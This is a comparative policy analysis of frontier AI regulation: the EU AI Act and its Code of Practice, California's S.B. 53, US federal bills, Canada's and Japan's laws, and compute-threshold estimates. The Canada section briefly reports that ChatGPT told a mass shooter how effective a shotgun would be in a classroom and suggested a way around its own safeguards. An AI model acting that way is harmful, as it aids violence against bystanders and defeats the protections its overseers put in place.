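According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model's training and testing, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The current legal text in the European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

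The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Systemic risk, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, comes specifically from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and could significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

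A provider of such a model has four more duties. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that run it from attack. These duties apply even if every customer uses the model for something harmless.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

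The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk gives engineers little practical guidance. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

A company that follows the Code first writes a safety framework that sets out its tests and the level of risk it will accept. Once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, the Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission. The company then looks for specific dangers, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It tests for each one, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with the level in its framework. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*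 (Pistillo, 2025) notes that signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

The company also sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so the AI Office should get some warning of the self-improvement that worries supporters of the American and British bans.

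Outside evaluators must also test the model unless, according to CSIS, it is similar to one that is already safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that even with these exceptions, the requirement went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The similarity exception could matter a lot for companies that release small updates every few weeks, since each version may resemble the last even if the tenth is very different from the first.

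The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for each kind of serious incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These categories are much broader than California's, which mostly require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach in July looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would probably have had five days to report it if its models were on the EU market at the time. But the Code has no equivalent of the 24-hour deadline that California, New York and Illinois set when someone's life is in immediate danger.

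As under S.B. 53, the company decides how much risk is acceptable, but in the EU a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

### A small model that screens job applicants

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions. By the usual rule of thumb, the training takes about 1.8 × 10^19 operations. Two hundred employers use the model to choose whom to interview.

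The EU AI Act covers this product because of its use, regardless of the model's size. The high-risk list in an annex to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, expressly includes AI that filters job applications.

S.B. 53 would not cover the product if the company sold it in California. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations is more than five million times the compute used to train the product. The harm would also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, because a biased model could turn away thousands of qualified women without causing deaths or property damage. Ordinary discrimination law could still apply.

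The Sanders-Casar bill would not cover the product either. The model is far below the bill's compute threshold and does only one job, so it cannot outperform people in most domains. It has none of the dangerous abilities the bill lists as precursors.

The result changes only slightly if the company builds its product on a frontier model from OpenAI. S.B. 53 still wouldn't apply, because a business that connects its software to someone else's model is not training a frontier model, as Fine explains in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. In the EU, the Lyon company would be responsible for the high-risk system and OpenAI for the model inside it. If OpenAI made the hiring product itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

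The Act's coverage is still mostly theoretical, because the high-risk duties for hiring systems do not start until 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then must meet them only if its provider substantially modifies it afterward. The Lyon company therefore has a reason to launch its system before then and change it as little as possible.

### A frontier model that never leaves the company

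An American developer could train a model well above every threshold, keep it private, and use it to write code for the next model. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers a model that a company keeps to itself. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and in everyday language an unreleased model is not on the market. Pistillo calls the question open but finds several arguments that the Act does cover such a model.

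The argument he finds more persuasive relies on the difference between a model and a system. A model needs access to code, tools and computers to be useful to the developer's staff, and that access makes it part of a system. The Act applies when a provider supplies a system "for own use in the Union". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, adds that a model counts as being on the market once its provider has built it into such a system. If engineers in the developer's Paris office used a coding agent based on the private model, the developer would therefore have all the systemic-risk duties.

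The same recital contains the best argument against coverage. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, the duties do not apply to a provider's own model if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the exemption was most likely meant for less capable models. However, a recital only helps to interpret the articles, and no article clearly mentions internal use.

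The Commission's guidelines count internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others. Using a private model to write code for the next commercial model might qualify. The developer could argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves, so the private model was useful but not essential. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

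The developer could also rely on an exemption for AI that it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product. Under this approach, a small model trained to deceive people so that researchers can study deception would probably be exempt, but an agent that improves the company's next product would not. He admits the line is blurry, since a general discovery about training often ends up in a product later.

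The Act's coverage also depends on where a model and its output are used. The Act would probably not apply if the developer's staff used the model only in San Francisco and nobody in Europe used its output, but it might if the company shared that output with researchers in its Paris office. Coverage would then depend on where employees work, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

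The gap is smaller for models that a company plans to sell. Providers must manage systemic risks over a model's whole lifecycle, which the Commission considers to start with the first large pre-training run, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A developer therefore cannot wait until just before launch to begin assessing those risks. The difficult case is a model that the developer never releases or has not yet decided to release.

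S.B. 53 is much clearer, because its duties for large developers expressly cover internal use. The Sanders-Casar bill would go furthest, because its pause applies to development, so the company could not train such a model during the pause even if it never planned to release it.

| | Small hiring model | Frontier model used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered as a high-risk use, with duties from December 2027 | Unclear, and partly dependent on a link to the EU |
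| S.B. 53 | Not covered, because it is far too small | Covered, with duties to assess and report the risk |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not covered, because it is far too limited | Covered, and development would have to stop during the pause |

### Practices and capabilities

The EU AI Act prohibits certain practices but bans no model for its capability alone. A company could in principle build a superintelligence in Munich and sell it across Europe if it met its duties under the Act and the AI Office did not object. The Sanders-Casar bill and the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would forbid the same system even if it were used only to find cures for cancer. A simple chatbot that exploited elderly people's confusion to take their savings could violate the Act, but neither bill would cover it.

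The Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but such an order would address a problem with that particular model, not ban a capability. An equally capable model with better safeguards could stay on sale.

Two new prohibitions, which began on 2 December 2026, come closer to targeting what AI can do. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, they apply to systems designed for this purpose and to those that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A general image generator could therefore break the law because of an ability its developer never advertised, but the developer can keep selling it if it adds effective safeguards.

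The Act's rules for models with systemic risk, like S.B. 53, regulate companies based on how powerful their models are rather than how the models are used. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Both laws use training compute to identify the models they cover, and the duties they impose largely overlap.

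CSIS argues that the American and European rules are similar because they developed together, with many of the same people and companies involved. Bengio, for example, supported California's S.B. 1047 before he worked on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both the Code and the California report that led to S.B. 53.

The EU counts harm to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation among the risks, while the American laws concentrate on deaths and very large financial losses. California also relies more on public disclosure. Under the Code, companies send full documents to the AI Office and are asked to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. Despite these differences, the EU's systemic-risk rules are fairly similar to S.B. 53. They resemble it more than they resemble the rest of the AI Act, and S.B. 53 is closer to them than to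 the Sanders-Casar bill.

Hacker and colleagues think the focus on the most advanced models is a mistake, because much weaker models can spread discrimination and false information through society. If two hundred employers use the same biased hiring model, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be shut out of a whole industry. The Act's definition of systemic risk would not cover this, because the harm comes from how widely employers use the model.

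The criticism is partly right. The Act's high-risk tier covers discrimination in hiring, but it requires each provider to examine its own product, and no one has to assess the effects of most of an industry buying the same one. However, adding such harms to the systemic-risk rules would require the AI Office to monitor a very large number of ordinary products as well as a few frontier developers.

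### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but not its duties for frontier models. It amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
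| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older systems |
| New bans on sexual imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

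The extra time for older models makes little difference at the frontier, because companies have replaced most of the models they were selling in mid-2025.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss problems with a company, and to use its formal powers if talking is not enough. This is a sensible way to begin while testing methods are still developing, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies are complying.

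The AI Office may also be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Most of the leading developers have signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

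### What France, Germany and Italy add

National laws add almost nothing to the AI Act's rules for frontier models. Italy passed the EU's first general national AI law, Law 132 of 2025, which took effect in October 2025, but it expressly creates no obligations for general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. The law makes harmful deepfakes a crime, requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and sets rules for AI in health care, the courts and the professions. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, which could affect some hiring software well before the Act's high-risk duties begin.

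France and Germany do not appear to have frontier laws of their own either. They mainly have to decide which national regulators will enforce the rules on how AI is used. France has planned to divide the work among existing bodies, including its data protection and consumer protection authorities. Neither country's regulators supervise frontier models directly, because the AI Office does that for the whole EU, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A French regulator that wanted a developer's technical documents could ask the AI Office to request them.

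The AI Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them, much like the federal ceiling on state AI laws that some members of Congress want in the United States. France therefore could not easily pass a stricter version of California's law. It might have more freedom to copy the UK's proposed ban on superintelligence, because the Act leaves national security to the member states and the British bill defines superintelligence as a threat to national security. No member state has tested that argument in court.

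## What have Canada and Japan legislated?

Neither Canada nor Japan has binding rules specifically for frontier developers. Canada's government proposed safety duties for general-purpose AI in 2023, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and has no penalties. Both countries support the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary G7 scheme for developers of advanced AI.

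### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. AIDA would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the government to define them later. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, said businesses and legislators had asked for more clarity, and he sent a House of Commons committee a long set of amendments in November 2023.

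The amendments listed seven high-impact uses: employment decisions, access to services, biometric identification and assessment, online content moderation, health care and emergency services, court decisions, and policing. They would have let the cabinet add or remove uses. Before putting a system for any of these uses on the market, a company would have had to assess the harm and bias it might cause, test its safeguards and allow for human oversight. This part of AIDA resembled the EU's high-risk tier.

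General-purpose systems, defined as any AI designed for use in many fields, had their own duties. The definition had no compute or revenue threshold, so a startup's modest chatbot could have had the same basic duties as ChatGPT. The government could have reduced this effect by writing different regulations for different types of system.

Before releasing a general-purpose system, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, and make its best efforts to let people recognize AI-generated output. An outside assessor would then have checked only whether the company had met these requirements, and the company would not have needed the government's approval. California and New York require no such check, and Illinois requires annual audits that are not tied to releases.

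The duties after release were stricter than California's in one way. Suppose a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent, and the police arrest that person before anyone gets hurt. Once the company confirmed that its safeguards were failing against a serious risk, it would have had to stop operating the chatbot until it fixed them, and send a report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. California's S.B. 53 would probably not require a report, since nobody was hurt.

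AIDA's main weakness was that it applied only once a company offered a system commercially. The minister's guide to the amendments expressly excluded research and development, so the law probably would not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing.

Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because the department that would have enforced AIDA promotes the AI industry. The amendments moved investigations from the minister to the commissioner, who could have entered offices and tested models. But the commissioner would still have worked in the same department, and the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix problems.

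*Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (2023), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, found the amended version clearer but still flawed. The committee never voted on the amendments. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. C-27 lapsed as a result, as government bills do when a session ends.

### What Canada has proposed since

Mark Carney's government has not revived AIDA. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, which would require AI chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. A separate privacy bill, C-36, would require organizations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). A new digital regulator would enforce both.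 Neither bill appears to deal with stolen model weights, loss of control or the internal use of unreleased models.

C-34 was still before Parliament in late September. Setting up the regulator should take about 18 months after the bill passes, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Even if Parliament passed the bill in January 2027, the regulator might not be ready until mid-2028.

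A mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 has increased the pressure to act. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had told the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had suggested a way around its own safeguards. Carney responded that Parliament would address AI safety that session, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill. The shooting has focused the debate on what chatbots tell individual users, which most frontier laws don't cover, and eight deaths would not meet California's definition of a catastrophe.

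No bill or motion specifically on frontier or superintelligent AI appears to have reached Canada's Parliament by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" international ban on superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators from several parties support the campaign, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy of ControlAI also asked a Commons committee to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in Canada. Unlike the group's UK bill, the Canadian statement sets only a general aim, so its supporters have not had to agree on definitions or offenses.

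The government has put more effort into international oversight. Carney wants a "technology stability board" like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. In September, Canada and 19 other countries called for work on an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, AI Minister Evan Solomon pointed to domestic legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

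On 3 December, Solomon called the proposed board urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled cyberattack on its online export control system. The attack affected at least 4,600 people and organizations. A board that could only make recommendations might help countries share warnings about such attacks, but it could not force a developer to secure its models.

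Canada is also paying for safety research. Under its national AI strategy, the government gave $50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It is also investing $150 million in work by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to build a safer kind of AI. The research could produce better tests and safeguards, but frontier developers would not be required to use them.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

In early 2024, Japan's government seemed to favor strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. A working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a law with binding duties for developers of the most powerful models. The government instead chose a much lighter law, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025. It took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to the OECD. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research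 and Development* describes the aim as making Japan the "friendliest country" for developing and using AI.

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the government's English translation, shows that the Act places few demands on developers. Most of its provisions direct the government to support research, share computing facilities, train specialists and use AI in its own work. The Act lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as harms that AI can facilitate. But it has no category for frontier models, so the same general provisions apply to a spam filter and to the most capable model.

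Japan's prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every other minister and drafts a national basic plan. The government must issue guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. When misuse of AI violates people's rights, the government must analyze the case, consider countermeasures and give guidance or advice to those involved.

Companies that develop or use AI in their business "must cooperate" with government measures, while ordinary citizens only have to "endeavor" to cooperate. However, the Act does not specify what cooperation involves. It gives officials no power to search an office, seize records or test a model without the developer's consent, and it contains no penalties.

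If a developer refused a government request for its test results on biological weapons, it might violate the duty to cooperate, but officials could not fine it under the Act. They could advise it to comply, warn the public, or stop buying its products. These measures might be enough to persuade a large Japanese company, since businesses in Japan often follow official guidance to protect their relationship with regulators, but a foreign developer with no office in the country would have much less to lose.

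The cabinet approved the first basic plan in December 2025, and the headquarters adopted guidelines the same month. The plan's principles include promoting innovation while reducing risks, and adapting policy quickly as circumstances change. Neither document creates enforceable duties for developers. No binding Japanese proposal on frontier models appears to have followed in 2026. Stricter rules could come later, because the Act requires the government to review how the law is working and respond to changes abroad. It sets no date for the review.

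### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The main standard that Canada and Japan share is the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 adopted in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. The code applies to organizations developing the most advanced AI systems, whereas Japan's own law does not focus on such systems.

The Hiroshima code lists 11 voluntary actions for developers. These include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights from theft, publishing their risk management policies, and helping users identify AI-generated content. California later made much of this compulsory for large developers, but the code has no deadline for incident reports and no regulator to enforce it.

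The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part fill in a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers so readers can compare how two companies handle the same risk. The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can describe its best practices at length while saying little about its failures. The scheme therefore has the same weakness as the published safety frameworks that SaferAI found vague, and it lacks California's penalties for misleading statements.

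Canada and Japan backed another voluntary agreement in November 2026. The French-led declaration promises a public collection of standardized risk assessments and early warnings about serious cyber and AI control incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Early warnings would usefully supplement the Hiroshima scheme, whose questionnaires are too slow for an emergency, but a company could still delay a warning that might embarrass it.

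### A dangerous model from abroad

Suppose an American company offers a new model in Vancouver and Osaka, and local researchers find that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

| Text | Would it cover the company? | What could the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AIDA, as amended | Yes, because the company offers the model in Canada | Test the model and, if serious harm was imminent, order the company to withdraw it |
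| Canada's Bill C-34 | Yes, if the model runs a chatbot | Require safeguards, if weapons instructions count as harmful content |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Probably | Analyze the case, advise the company and ask for cooperation |
| Hiroshima code | Only if the company chooses to take part | Read its published answers and ask it to act |

AIDA would have given Canada the strongest response, but it never became law. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that Japan's Act does not expressly mention foreign companies, although discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them. Whether it does makes little practical difference, because the government can only give advice.

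Even under AIDA, Canada could not have recalled a model once a company had published its weights, or stopped a criminal in a third country from using the model to attack Canadian computers.

### Is it better to wait?

The main difficulty for countries without a frontier developer is governing models from companies they "cannot license or tax", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Canada's Cohere trains general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place it below California's compute threshold, so a Canadian copy of S.B. 53 would currently have no domestic company to regulate. C-34 roughly matches the approach Anton Leicht recommends. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he thinks countries without a frontier developer can do little to restrain frontier development and should concentrate on how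 people use AI.

AIDA's failure is another argument for a modest approach. Canada spent two and a half years on an ambitious bill and ended up with no duties, while Japan at least has a law it can build on. Existing laws can also cover some harms. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that the Criminal Code and C-34 together would give police and prosecutors adequate tools, so Canada did not need new AI offenses.

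Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warns that a few Silicon Valley companies could use regulation to keep out competitors, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). This concern is reasonable for a licensing system, but less so for incident reports. Cohere would also benefit from lighter rules, and the Canadian government has its own reason to be lenient with developers because it is investing $1.6 billion in the company.

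Champagne argued against waiting in his 2023 letter because once AI is everywhere, it becomes hard to change what people expect of it or to repair the harm it has caused. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law center at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that voluntary standards do not work without regulators to follow up, and pointed to the families in Tumbler Ridge.

Schwab and colleagues found similar weaknesses across the 20 jurisdictions they mapped. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Most prohibitions covered uses of AI rather than its capabilities, so authorities often have to wait for harm before they can act.

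Canada and Japan might still benefit from stricter rules elsewhere. If EU law leads a company to train its model to refuse questions about weapons, the company will probably sell the same safer model in Canada and Japan. But it can easily send safety documents only to EU regulators. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers who disagree about how much EU rules will change companies' behavior in other markets. Safeguards built into the model seem the most likely to spread, and incident reports the least likely.

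Both countries could therefore start by requiring frontier developers that sell to their residents to submit the safety frameworks and incident reports they already prepare for California or the EU. This would cost the companies little, and neither country would have to invent its own tests. Officials could warn hospitals, laboratories and network operators about a dangerous model before anyone used it against them, though the requirement would not keep the model off the market.

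## Which models and companies does each law or bill cover?

Most existing laws and bills use training compute to determine which models they cover, and a company's revenue to determine how heavy its duties are. The superintelligence bans, including the one from Sanders and Casar, define their main target by what an AI can do.

| Law or bill | Models covered | Companies covered | Who can change the test |
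|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Any provider on the EU market | European Commission, which can also designate individual models |
| California S.B. 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Any developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | As in California, but not universities' academic research | Legislature, though a state office can write rules |
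| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Any developer, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Under Secretary of Commerce, but only upward |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the covered AI | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 operations | Any developer | Secretary of Energy, with Congress's approval |
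| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause only | 10^25 operations or more | Any developer | New secretary for AI |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Secretary of Commerce |
| American AI Security Act | Left to regulations | Developers of those models | Commerce Department |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Based on abilities, with no compute threshold | Anyone | Home secretary, for precursors |

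### Which operations count

S.B. 53 covers only foundation models, which learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The FRONTIER Act text on Trahan's website uses nearly the same definition. That text gives the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, but the sponsors clearly mean 10^26.

Both texts count the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text, then another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold during the second stage. This rule stops a company from avoiding the law by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

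### How to estimate training compute

The usual rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations in training, 6 × parameters × training tokens, applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to predict the next token. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

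Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of California's. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both.

Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used an eighth of its parameters on each token, its training would take about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and California's law would no longer cover it.

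Outsiders often don't know a model's size, so they may estimate compute from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives the example of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Together they can perform about 4 × 10^20 low-precision operations per second. In three months at 40% of full speed, they would complete about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, 13 times California's threshold.

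### How many models are above each threshold?

The research institute Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers. Another 22 models might belong on the list. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the total by December 2026 was certainly higher.

Epoch AI estimates that two of the listed models exceed the 10^26 threshold. It puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but it calls the Claude figure speculative and gives a range that extends below the threshold. In a separate summary, Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

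| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | About 10^27 | Yes | Very probably |

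The Mythos figure comes from the LessWrong discussion, which gives the same estimate for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. A second LessWrong discussion, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for what is probably Mythos 5. These are outsiders' calculations, but they fit the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer that kept pace after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 would have reached about 10^27 by late 2026.

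There is no complete public count for December 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It counts a model and its later refinements as one. xAI and Anthropic have probably passed 10^26. OpenAI and, given its resources, Google very likely have too.

These figures contradict Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which says that no current foundation model meets S.B. 53's threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. xAI released Grok-3 seven months before Newsom signed the law, and Epoch's estimate of the model's training compute would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below the threshold. Brookings also counts five to eight companies under the law. That is hard to reconcile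 with its claim that no model meets the threshold, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a frontier model or starting to train one.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and training compute that grows fivefold a year increases tenfold in about 17 months. A developer near the frontier that only just met the EU's threshold in early 2025 could have met California's by the middle of 2026.

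### Revenue, spending and cost

S.B. 53 counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates from every source in the previous calendar year. Epoch lists a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If Aramco trained a model with ten times as many operations and came under California's law, its oil sales would immediately make it a large frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous 36 months. The very large tier requires over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The bill applies these tests at the start of every month and includes affiliates.

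The federal bill's spending test covers some young companies that California treats as small. For example, a laboratory that earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI each year would have $60 million in total revenue and $1.2 billion in total spending after three years. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would count as large under the federal bill but not under S.B. 53.

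Under both texts, a laboratory that sells nothing could raise $10 billion from investors and build a dangerous model for internal use without reaching the large tier. It would have the basic duties of a frontier developer, but not the duty to publish a safety framework. A test that counted either revenue or spending would close this gap. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill was even more lenient because it set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers too. FPF notes that the state laws have no such threshold for them.

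The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses a threshold based on the cost of computing instead of the number of operations, covering an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the going U.S. rate for cloud computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the rate, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by using its own data center and reporting a lower internal cost.

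Converting the $100 million into computing operations allows a comparison with California's threshold. If renting one H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at the speed and 40% utilization used earlier. According to Epoch's November figures, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If cloud prices fell accordingly, the same budget would buy about 2.1 × 10^26 operations after one year and 3.2 × 10^26 after two, raising the bill's effective threshold.

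The Kill Switch Act would also cover companies that did not train the model. A business that sells a hosted service built on another company's AI would be covered if it earned at least $500 million a year from that service. The bill applies only to companies that make the technology available to others, so it would not cover a model used only by the developer's own staff. It also exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

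### What compute misses

Developers keep finding better training methods, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This may be partly because xAI lacked some of its competitors' improvements in training methods.

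Sparse models are an example of an efficiency gain. The second LessWrong discussion estimates that using an eighth of the parameters at a time has about the same benefit as tripling the compute of a dense model. By that estimate, a sparse model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could match a dense one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, but S.B. 53 would cover only the dense model.

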